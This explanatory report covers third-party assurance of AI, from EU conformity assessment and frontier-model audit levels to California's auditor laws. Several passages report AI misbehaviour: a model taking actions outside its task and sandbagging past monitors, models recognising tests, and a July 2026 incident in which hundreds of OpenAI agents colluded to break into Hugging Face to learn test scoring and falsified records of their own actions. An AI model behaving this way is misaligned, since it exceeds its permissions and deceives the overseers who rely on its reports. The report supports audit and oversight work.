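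Machinery moved from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, so AI in a factory robot will follow requirements under machinery law instead of Article 43. A change on cybersecurity may be more useful for software. A high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Small companies can use a simplified form for their technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept.

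The amendments also gave the Commission a part in assessment. Its AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents would be in the first group. If Marrowby's tool uses another company's model, a national authority would supervise it instead.

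When one of these systems is high-risk and needs a third-party assessment, the AI Office must have it assessed before it goes on sale. The Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and the provider pays them directly. This applies mainly to biometric systems, because the AI Office's responsibility for companies that build on their own models excludes regulated products, and most Annex III uses need no outside assessor. The Commission would have no conformity assessment to arrange for a coding agent with an ordinary purpose.

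### Notified bodies and their capacity

The rules on designating notified bodies have applied since 2 August 2025, but few providers can yet count on finding one. Team-NB, an association of medical-device notified bodies, warned before the amendments became law that designation could begin only after the EU and the member states had adopted further implementing rules. It thought this might happen in early 2027. If so, none of its members will be designated under the AI Act by the end of 2026. The Commission publishes a list of notified bodies, which providers can check before signing a contract.

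The list should also show what each body may assess. Regulation 2026/1744 introduced codes for kinds of product, for three kinds of biometric system and for the underlying technology. A body with the code for remote biometric identification cannot assess emotion recognition systems unless it also has the code for those. The codes work much like the schedules that UKAS publishes for certifiers.

Bodies that already assess products under Section A can make a single application and undergo one assessment for designation under both the product's own law and the AI Act, where the product's law allows it. A body that works under several product laws has to apply for AI Act designation only once.

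They can also assess AI in those products before they are designated, if their existing notification covered certain AI Act requirements, including independence and suitable expertise. Regulation 2026/1744 gives them 18 months from its entry into force to apply for full designation, but it does not end their power to assess when that period expires. The condition on expertise may be the greater obstacle, because a body whose staff know heart valves well but have never tested a machine-learning system cannot rely on its existing notification alone.

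Team-NB doubts that the extra year for regulated products is enough. It says lawmakers let almost two years go largely unused, and that less than two years would remain from early 2027 to designate notified bodies and then assess every medical device that needs it. It expects bottlenecks and warns of "a failed implementation of the AI Act for medical devices". The association represents companies that want an easy path to designation, so some of its alarm may be tactical. But it is right that missing standards will leave more manufacturers needing notified bodies, which are in short supply. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment if they apply harmonised standards, but for high-risk AI that option now requires standards or specifications covering all of Articles 8 to 15, which do not yet exist.

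Biometric providers may have the tightest schedule, because their rules apply eight months earlier and they have no assessors already in place under a product law. If designation opens in February 2027, a notified body would have ten months to recruit specialists, get designated and finish its first assessments. A face-recognition company that cannot get an assessment slot by 2 December 2027 would have to delay its new product.

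## Audits of frontier model developers

Marrowby's conformity assessment covers its hiring tool, but another company made the language model that scores the CVs. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) explains that the AI Act treats systems and models separately. Developers of general-purpose models that could pose "systemic" risks have their own duties, such as testing the models for dangerous capabilities. No notified body certifies the model, so it has no CE marking for Marrowby to check.

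Platform certificates don't fully assess a model or its developer either. Osterfield, the cloud provider, could guard its servers perfectly while a model running on them helps a criminal write malware. Adversarial tests of Lintwhistle's coding agent might expose some of the model's weaknesses, but only with the agent's instructions, filters and permissions in place. They wouldn't show what the model can do without those limits, or how its developer uses stronger, unreleased versions.

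Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if the model has also been audited. They call a model "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available. Outsiders now assess these models mainly through pre-release tests, reviews of developers' own risk reports, and evaluations under an EU code of practice.

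### Testing before release

Outside testers try to find out whether a new model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, whether it pursues goals its developer didn't intend, and whether its safeguards hold when someone attacks them. According to Hurel and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

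METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in 2025. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating but suggested that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR did not assess the model's alignment (whether it reliably follows intended goals) or the risk of misuse.

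Testers can have much less time than that. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, had about three days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026, according to MindStudio, a software vendor. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Apollo found Astra falsified data much less than Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. AISI also tested Astra and found that in a minority of cases it took actions outside its task, including simulated attacks on a software supply chain, even when the instructions stated the limits explicitly. Three days may be long enough to find a common failure, but finding no rare failures in that time would be weak evidence that the model has none.

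The version outsiders test may also differ from the one customers get. AISI tested GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026, and OpenAI then reported that it had fixed a problem and that its own external testers had confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that AISI could not verify the final configuration, so readers had to rely on OpenAI's account.

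Developers can also choose their testers. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. METR did test Anthropic's new models, and Anthropic wrote that METR's findings were consistent with its own assessment of how much the models speed up AI research. That is useful evidence on one risk, but it can't replace an examination by a different team with different tests.

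### Reviewing a developer's risk report

Some developers publish a written case that the risk from their models is acceptable, and outsiders can check the reasoning. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers only that argument, not other parts of the report such as the sections on chemical and biological weapons.

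METR worked on the review from 6 March to 27 April. Anthropic gave it an unpublished supplement with the questions from an internal staff survey and some results from monitoring for faster AI research. METR could discuss these with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. It also used material from an earlier review, including passages that Anthropic had removed from a public report.

Anthropic's main evidence was the survey, which 16 employees answered. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer, so even 16 answers of "unlikely" couldn't show that the chance was very low.

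Five employees initially gave other answers. Anthropic contacted all five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this claim.

METR judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate but agreed with its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR based its agreement on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a whole field of research. The review came too late to inform that model's release, and it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

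Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and METR wants future agreements to drop the veto. Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that the review was under way, so people could at least have noticed a veto. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review for the company's August risk report but had not used it, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* in the newsletter thezvi (2026).

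### External evaluation under the EU code

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, puts the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk into more practical terms. According to Hurel and colleagues, signatories commit to giving independent external evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this includes access to a model's internal components and to versions without safety measures. Evaluators need those versions to find out what the model could do if its safeguards failed.

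The code does not define appropriate access. One signatory might give evaluators three days of ordinary queries while another gives them two months with the model's internals, and both could argue they had kept their commitment. Even if Marrowby's supplier has signed the code, Marrowby still has to ask who evaluated the model, for how long and with what access.

### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale that would show these differences. In the audits they envisage, outsiders would use non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects, such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use.

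Each audit would have an AI Assurance Level (AAL), which tells readers how much confidence to place in its conclusions.

| Level | What auditors examine | Access | Time | Confidence it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One AI system and the decisions around it, using the auditors' own tests | Queries to several versions, with some safety filters switched off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents and interviews | A few weeks to a few months | No glaring problems in what they tested, if the company's statements are true |
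| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and the company's wider practices, with a sample of its own tests repeated | Part of the model's internals; samples of training and testing logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | Months at least | Practice matches policy in the areas sampled; sophisticated fraud could escape notice |
| AAL-3, high | Potentially everything the company does, with major decisions reviewed as they happen | All models, including their weights; training data; records of computing use; all relevant staff | Several years | The conclusion is very likely true, and most concealment would come to light |
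| AAL-4, very high | The whole company, its hardware and the monitoring tools themselves | Tamper-evident records; inspections at short notice; full access for several separate audit teams | Continuous | The conclusion holds even if a well-resourced company tries to deceive the auditors |

A high assurance level means the auditors are confident in their finding, whether it is good or bad. For example, they could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are very poor.

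According to the proposal, AAL-1 matches the best current practice. METR's review of Anthropic's report seems to be at this level, since it took about seven weeks and relied heavily on what Anthropic supplied. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. AAL-3 and AAL-4 need technology that doesn't yet exist, such as reliable ways to prove how a company has used its computing power, and might be ready in 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

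At AAL-1, an auditor might report that the model never reliably helped with a new kind of cyberattack during three weeks of queries. At AAL-2, the auditor could also confirm that the company had run its own tests as described and followed its release rules. The auditor would also check that the model examined was the one in public use, which would help with the kind of doubt AISI had about GPT-5.5.

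Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, organisations that could gain work or influence if the idea spread. The recommendation to audit more therefore deserves close scrutiny, though Brundage and colleagues openly describe what each level would miss.

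The levels do not measure how demanding the auditors' standard is, so even an AAL-4 audit might show with great certainty that a developer had met a weak rule. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits need meaningful standards, and California's designated verifiers will need them too.

### Access and secrecy

The higher levels require information that developers have good reasons to guard. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Training logs can reveal trade secrets, and attackers can use internal incident reports to find weak defences. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and its weights ended up on a public file-sharing network.

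RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, set up a taskforce on this problem with support from Google. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, including people from AI companies, evaluation groups and cybersecurity, and divided access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator sends questions and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and may let the evaluator train the model further. White-box access covers everything, including weights and training data.

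The taskforce rated the risk that each type of access could lead to problems such as theft, tampering or accidental leaks. Permission to change a model's internals carries the most risk, because an intruder could use it to plant hidden behaviour. Even black-box access carries some risk, because a competitor can send huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. The taskforce calls its ratings indicative, and many rest on expert judgement because companies disclose few incidents.

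Its proposed answers come largely from ordinary cybersecurity:

- Evaluators examine weights inside a secure environment that prevents them from copying anything out.
- Each evaluator gets only the access that the task requires, and it expires automatically.
- Developers screen evaluators' staff and keep logs of their sessions.
- Contracts require evaluators to destroy data afterwards and report any breach.

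The taskforce also wants developers and evaluators to agree on common terms for access, adopt shared security practices and exchange information about incidents. It doesn't say how much access is sufficient.

Some of these controls could weaken an audit. A developer that can read the session logs learns which questions the auditors ask and could train its next model to answer them well. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that prevent the company from observing or influencing the tests. One compromise would be to log how much data leaves the environment but keep the auditors' questions private. Restricting access to an agreed task is harder to reconcile with a thorough audit, because auditors have to be able to follow up on unexpected findings.

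RUSI's framework deals more with models, data and computers than with people, but an auditor who wants to know why a company released a model despite a poor test result needs meeting notes and interviews. For such material, Brundage and colleagues suggest methods that companies already use in takeovers, such as letting a small team read sensitive documents on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it.

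Technical solutions are at an earlier stage. Anthropic and AISI have tried software that lets each side keep its secrets during a test, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

### When a model recognises a test

Even an auditor with full access can get a misleading result if the model behaves better during tests than in normal use. Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 2% of real tasks but never does so when it detects a test. If it detects 900 of an auditor's 1,000 tests, the auditor should expect about two failures, all from the other 100. The measured rate would be about 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate. Running 100,000 tests of the same kind would reduce the margin of error around 0.2% but would not bring the estimate closer to 2%.

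In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 (patterns of activity inside the network) seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. Futurum Group reports that, under adversarial testing, GPT-6 Astra could underperform on purpose without being detected, even by monitoring systems built to catch this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings.

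If the developer gives them access, auditors can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and look for signs that it has recognized a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at AISI studied whether four models would sabotage safety research and whether the models could tell a test from real use. The researchers could read the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. Such evidence may also become less useful, because Astra's written reasoning is shorter than its predecessor's and gives monitors less to examine.

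More realistic tests would help, as would comparing a model's test results with records of what it does for customers. Auditors with grey-box or white-box access can also look inside the network for signs that the model recognises it is being tested. Auditors can rely less on the model's behaviour under test by checking whether managers followed the release rules and which systems an agent had permission to reach. Records of an agent's actions are useful too, provided the agent can't alter them.

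### What outsiders established after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The main model involved was internal, so customers would have learned very little about it from a certificate for an OpenAI product. OpenAI invited METR to investigate, and two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

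METR and OpenAI agreed beforehand on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration and the test's own role. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the team received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. It also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. It could not question the main model, which OpenAI had shut down, or search OpenAI's systems directly.

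About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack's main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, and that agents had joined despite recognising that the attack was outside their task. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, which were all small experiments as far as METR could tell.

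The extra visits greatly improved the investigation. OpenAI had planned for two days and first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided a much larger set. Until the third visit, the investigators mistook one agent's name for a project phase.

METR also checked whether the larger set was complete. It picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From the matches, it estimated that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board. Auditors can check many kinds of records this way, by drawing a sample from one source and looking for matching records in another. But OpenAI supplied both sources here, so the check would miss any event absent from both.

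Three people could not read more than a thousand long transcripts in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The agents made mistakes that the team didn't notice for some time. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that Sol's analysis was deceptive but was not confident that it would have detected deception.

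The agreed questions did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage, the company's plans to prevent a repeat, or a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published its own findings on the same day, 26 August. METR had not seen that document in advance and did not check its claims, so the shared date should not be read as an endorsement.

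OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR says it identified in the text every redaction that was important to its conclusions. METR took no fee, but it depends on good relations with AI companies and acknowledges that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It stands by its findings but says this concern affected some of its decisions during drafting and redaction.

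## Who may audit, and who pays

METR charged OpenAI nothing for its investigation but still needed OpenAI's goodwill. Most AI auditors depend more heavily on the company they examine, because it both chooses and pays them. Standards bodies and legislators have responded with detailed rules on who is competent to audit. Their rules on payment are much less detailed, although a large field experiment in India suggests that payment strongly affects what auditors report.

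### What an auditor has to know

The rules for certifiers of AI management systems are in ISO/IEC 42006, published as ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025). Each auditor needs:

- a university education or equivalent professional training
- four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI
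- 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems
- at least ten days of auditing, or three full management-system audits, in the past five years.

Every auditor must understand AI in general, but the team can divide the specialist knowledge among its members. Together they must know all 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001, the laws that apply to AI, and how to assess risk, data quality and bias. They must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to the part of the management system that failed. For example, if code from Lintwhistle's agent exposed patients' records, the team should be able to work out whether the cause was a missing test, a poor specification or an unapproved release.

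These requirements suit an audit of procedures, and none of them requires experience building or attacking a model. A data protection specialist with one year on AI projects could qualify after the training and enough supervised audits. That person might be very good at finding gaps in Lintwhistle's release records but might not know how to get the agent to send a password file to a stranger.

Team leaders need more experience, normally gained under someone who has already conducted three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Such people were scarce in 2025, when the standard was published, so it lets three information-security audits count instead until the end of 2027. Until then, a buyer may want to ask how many AI audits the team leader has done.

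PECB (2026), a company that certifies individuals, announced that UKAS, the British accreditation body, had accredited it in August 2026 for its qualifications in implementing and auditing AI management systems. Employers can use these qualifications to compare candidates, but a certification body still has to show that its whole audit team suits the client.

### Audit time and its price

ISO/IEC 42006 also sets the length of an audit, based mainly on how many people work on AI within the scope and on the company's role. The figures below come from Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* and are in auditor-days, so two auditors working three days count as six.

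| People working on AI | AI producer | AI developer or provider | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 11–15 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 46–65 | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

Suppose Lintwhistle has 12 people working on its agent. As a provider that uses other companies' models, it would get a four-day audit. If it also began training its own models, the audit would take eight days, or six if the certifier based the calculation on only the more demanding role. A company that wants a cheap audit therefore has a reason to declare fewer roles and count fewer people. The count should include contractors and part-time staff, converted to full-time equivalents. Sensiba lists leaving out support teams and outside suppliers among the common mistakes.

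The certifier has some defences against this. It must record how it arrived at the duration, and it can divide the time among its auditors but not reduce the total. Under NABCB's form, it must also add time if it needs to evaluate the client's corrections.

Audit time grows much more slowly than headcount. A firm with 150 people in several roles has 15 times the staff of a firm with ten but gets less than three times as many auditor-days, so its auditors have to rely on proportionally smaller samples.

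Sensiba gives durations but no prices. At an assumed rate of $2,000 a day, Lintwhistle's eight-day audit would cost $16,000, excluding travel and the yearly surveillance visits. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the most limited kind of frontier audit would cost at least $300,000, almost 19 times as much. The two audits have very different purposes, and the difference in price roughly indicates how little technical testing a buyer should expect from the cheaper one.

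### Keeping advice and auditing apart

A certifier may not certify a client's AI management system if it advises the client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out the client's internal audits, even under another name such as "assessment". Its auditors can point out that Lintwhistle's release records are incomplete, but they can't recommend a particular product to fix the problem. They may teach public courses if they stick to generic information.

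If a consultancy related to the certifier has advised the client, the recognised safeguard is for the certifier to wait two years before certifying that client. The same period applies to individual auditors who worked as the client's consultants. ISO/IEC 42006 also forbids certifiers to outsource these audits.

The rules on money are less specific. The certifier must evaluate its sources of income and show that commercial pressure does not compromise its impartiality, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier. If Lintwhistle finds its auditors too strict, it can look for a more lenient certifier when its certificate comes up for renewal. The auditors know this, and a ban on consultancy does not remove the pressure to be lenient.

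Certifiers must also carry insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to the client's turnover. According to a note in the standard, this covers damage from organisational failures to comply with ISO/IEC 42001 during certification, not product liability, so it doesn't necessarily give certifiers a financial reason to be careful about a dangerous product. If a customer lost data because of Lintwhistle's agent, the certifier's insurer might not pay.

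### Who approves the certifiers

Accreditation bodies check that certifiers follow these rules. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) opened its programme in January 2024, and ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems* reported 15 certifiers among the programme's early applicants and members. ANAB now requires certifiers to meet ISO/IEC 42006 and a rule of its own. The Dutch accreditation council, RvA, had accredited the British Standards Institution (BSI) by December 2024, according to BSI (2024).

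ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules on auditors' experience and audit time, came out in July 2025. Some certificates were issued earlier, including the one AWS announced in November 2024. Those audits may have been sound, but a buyer can't assume they met the current requirements.

UKAS took longer. It set up a technical committee, hired specialists and ran a pilot in which its assessors watched certifiers at work in the UK, the United States, China and India. In September 2025, UKAS listed seven certifiers as close to accreditation and 12 more in a second group. BSI (2025) announced on 17 November that it was the first to gain accreditation, about two months before the date that CEPA gives. By March 2026, a second British certifier had gained UKAS accreditation (Manufacturing Chemist, *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation*, 2026), and BSI had added ANAB's accreditation to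 its other two (BSI, 2026). Three bodies have therefore assessed BSI, but this does not necessarily make its audits stricter.

Accreditors depend on fees from the organisations they check, but those fees can be harder to negotiate than an auditor's. RvA (2025) publishes its charges in the Dutch government gazette. A body with up to three people doing accredited work pays €2,750 a year, and several other services cost €210 an hour. Under a rule in RvA (2022), the initial decision also includes a programme of which locations and parts of the scope its assessors will examine over the whole cycle.

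In some schemes, including AIUC-1 and HITRUST, the scheme's owner approves auditors itself, without a separate accreditor. The owner can act quickly and knows exactly what its standard requires. HITRUST also reviews each assessor's work, which is a closer check than an accreditor's occasional visit. But nobody outside the scheme has to confirm that the owner chooses and supervises auditors well.

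### Are there enough good auditors?

The UK government counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market in 2024, which together contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy. Independent third parties made up a relatively small part of the market, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department thinks the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035, but only if the country removes barriers to AI adoption.

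The government's roadmap identifies quality and skills as two of the main obstacles to AI assurance. Buyers struggle to tell good assurance from bad because the field has few settled standards. The work also requires a mix of technical, legal and ethical knowledge that few people have. The government therefore promised to help turn AI assurance into a profession, with a clearer skills framework, and to set up an innovation fund. Developing the profession before any licensing is sensible, since a licence would mean little without agreement on what a competent auditor can do.

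Even a large market can have too few auditors for some tasks. An expert in finding dangerous capabilities in frontier models may know nothing about medical devices, and the EU is short of notified bodies partly because too few people know both machine learning and a particular kind of product.

### California's registry of AI auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI. The first, AB 1405 (final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open an online registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

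A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. An ordinary ISO/IEC 42001 audit may fall outside this definition, since under the rules for certifiers a management-system audit "is not a legal compliance audit". But a certifier that also offered to check a frontier developer's controls under California's transparency law would probably have to register.

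Registration mostly requires disclosure. Auditors must tell the agency which laws they audit under, what accreditations they hold and which standards they use, and explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. They don't have to pass an examination or have a set number of years' experience. The people assigned to an audit must have the necessary skills between them, but the auditor decides whether they do unless the agency adopts more detailed standards.

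The rules on reports are stricter. The auditor must give the client the results and the evidence for them, suggest remedies where appropriate, and state any important gaps in the information or access it had. For instance, a report on Lintwhistle would have to mention that the company had refused to show the auditors its incident log. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years. However, the law does not require anyone to publish the report, so customers may never see it.

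Auditors may not examine their own work or take on an audit if a financial or personal interest would likely impair their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such an interest. A person who had an important role in the work under audit must wait 12 months after leaving the client before joining the audit team.

The rule on auditors taking jobs with their clients became weaker as the bill progressed. Earlier versions barred auditors from doing so for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and then immediately ask the client for a job.

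The law treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards as meeting its independence requirements. It also treats them as meeting its reporting requirements if their reports cover the required subject matter. The state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. The agency can investigate other auditors for misconduct, remove them from the registry and refer them to the Attorney General. The law also protects an auditor's employees who report violations, which may matter more than any formal inspection because employees see which findings are cut from the final draft.

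### Voluntary verifiers

The second law, SB 813, sets up California's system of independent verification organisations (IVOs). It applies to AI systems and models in general, not only those of frontier developers. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must set the application requirements and designation criteria by 1 January 2028.

The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. An IVO can accept payment from those companies at reasonable market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. A developer can still choose a different IVO the following year.

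Designated organisations will report annually to the agency and the legislature on their methods and on changes in their funding. The agency can suspend them for misrepresentation, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity, among other reasons.

No company has to hire an IVO, and the law does not require an audit to sell AI in California. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the two laws were "the first step" towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI welcomed the laws but would prefer federal requirements.

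### What an audit counts for in court

SB 813 originally offered developers a much larger reward than its later versions did. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises the versions, and LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) gives the dates.

The March 2025 version of the bill would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification at the time of an injury would have given the developer an affirmative defence, a legal ground for escaping liability. In May, legislators replaced that defence with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had exercised reasonable care. The rewrite of 5 January 2026 removed the presumption too.

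If Lintwhistle's agent destroyed a Fresno clinic's computer system and the clinic sued, the March draft would have allowed Lintwhistle to defend itself by proving that its agent held a certificate. Under the May draft, the court would have presumed that Lintwhistle had been careful, and the clinic would have needed evidence to the contrary, much of which Lintwhistle would hold.

Under the final law, the fact that someone performed an audit to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The wording refers to performing the audit, not passing it. If the auditors had warned Lintwhistle that its agent could delete live data and the company had done nothing, the clinic's lawyers would presumably want the jury to know.

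Without the presumption, developers have less reason to volunteer for an audit. But the presumption would have rewarded developers for certificates before anyone had shown that certificates predict careful behaviour, and injured customers would have borne the losses from bad ones. The final version lets courts give audits more weight if the audits prove reliable.

### Is it too early?

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. It and other business groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" in a joint letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The Chamber argued that auditors first needed common standards, professional credentials and consequences for misconduct. At a July 2025 hearing, it warned that a registry without standards would encourage audits of doubtful quality, according to Citizen Portal's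 AI-written summary, *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025).

The Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, replied by comparing AI audits to financial audits, which let businesses trust one another's accounts. The comparison supports the Chamber's case almost as much, because financial auditors have long had agreed rules to apply. The Alliance for Secure AI gave a better answer, pointing out that AI was becoming more capable while nobody had settled who was qualified to test it, and that the two bills would create the missing institutions. A state body could also update its standards more easily than legislators could amend a statute.

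The Chamber objected to SB 813 on more practical grounds. The bill then had a seven-person commission set the standards, and the Chamber argued that seven people could hardly be experts in healthcare, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. TechNet, a trade association, added that other states were designing their own schemes and that developers could face conflicting requirements.

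Legislators accepted part of this in August 2026, when they dropped the commission and gave the work to the agency, with advice from working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. They also told the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where feasible. The Chamber's original complaint about AB 1405 is still valid, though, because an auditor can register without passing any test of competence. The law's instruction to follow "widely recognized industry standards" applies only where appropriate ones exist.

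### Federal proposals

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would go further by having a federal centre license IVOs. The Assembly committee describes this draft, a proposal Anthropic published the same month, and a bill that the Illinois legislature had passed.

| | Who may audit | Must developers have an audit? | Who learns the result |
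|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1405 | Registered auditors | No | The client |
| California, SB 813 | Designated IVOs, for companies that want one | No | The law doesn't require publication |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | IVOs with a federal licence | Large frontier developers, twice a year | The federal centre, which publishes combined findings |
| Anthropic's proposal | Qualified evaluators; licensing left for study | Developers of advanced AI, regularly | The public, in a published review |
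| Illinois, SB 315 | Third parties that follow accepted auditing standards | Large frontier developers, every year | State authorities, with a public summary |

The federal draft contains the strongest controls on auditors. The centre would set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules and review their results. It could also revoke their licences and refer problems to the Attorney General. Developers would have to give auditors unredacted documents and access to staff.

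Anthropic's proposal is weaker on licensing but goes further on publication. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise generally publish their concerns, including about how the developer had treated them. METR had no such freedom when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report, because Anthropic had the right to veto the review. Anthropic also suggests that governments fund evaluators, or that developers pay into a common pool, so that no evaluator depends on one company.

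### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence for paying auditors differently comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to submit yearly environmental audits to the state regulator, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative over two years with the regulator's help (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

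They took 473 factories and randomly chose 233 of them for the new system. The rest continued to hire their own auditors. In the new system:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of factories soon after the audit and repeated some of the measurements. These visits are called back-checks.
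4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more.

Under the old arrangement, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit. They reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at once were more truthful in the factories where the new rules applied. This suggests that false reporting came mostly from auditors' incentives and not from a lack of skill.

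Factories in the new system also reduced their pollution modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction.

The experiment introduced all the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment might achieve little without back-checks, for instance, because an auditor could still save effort by inventing the readings. The results also depended on a regulator that could punish factories over the limit. More honest reports about an AI platform might not change the platform if nobody acted on them.

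### Which of these features AI schemes use

None of the AI schemes described so far assigns auditors at random. The closest equivalent is the EU's rule that the Commission arranges the assessment of certain high-risk systems. This gives the provider less control over who does the assessment, though the provider still pays for it.

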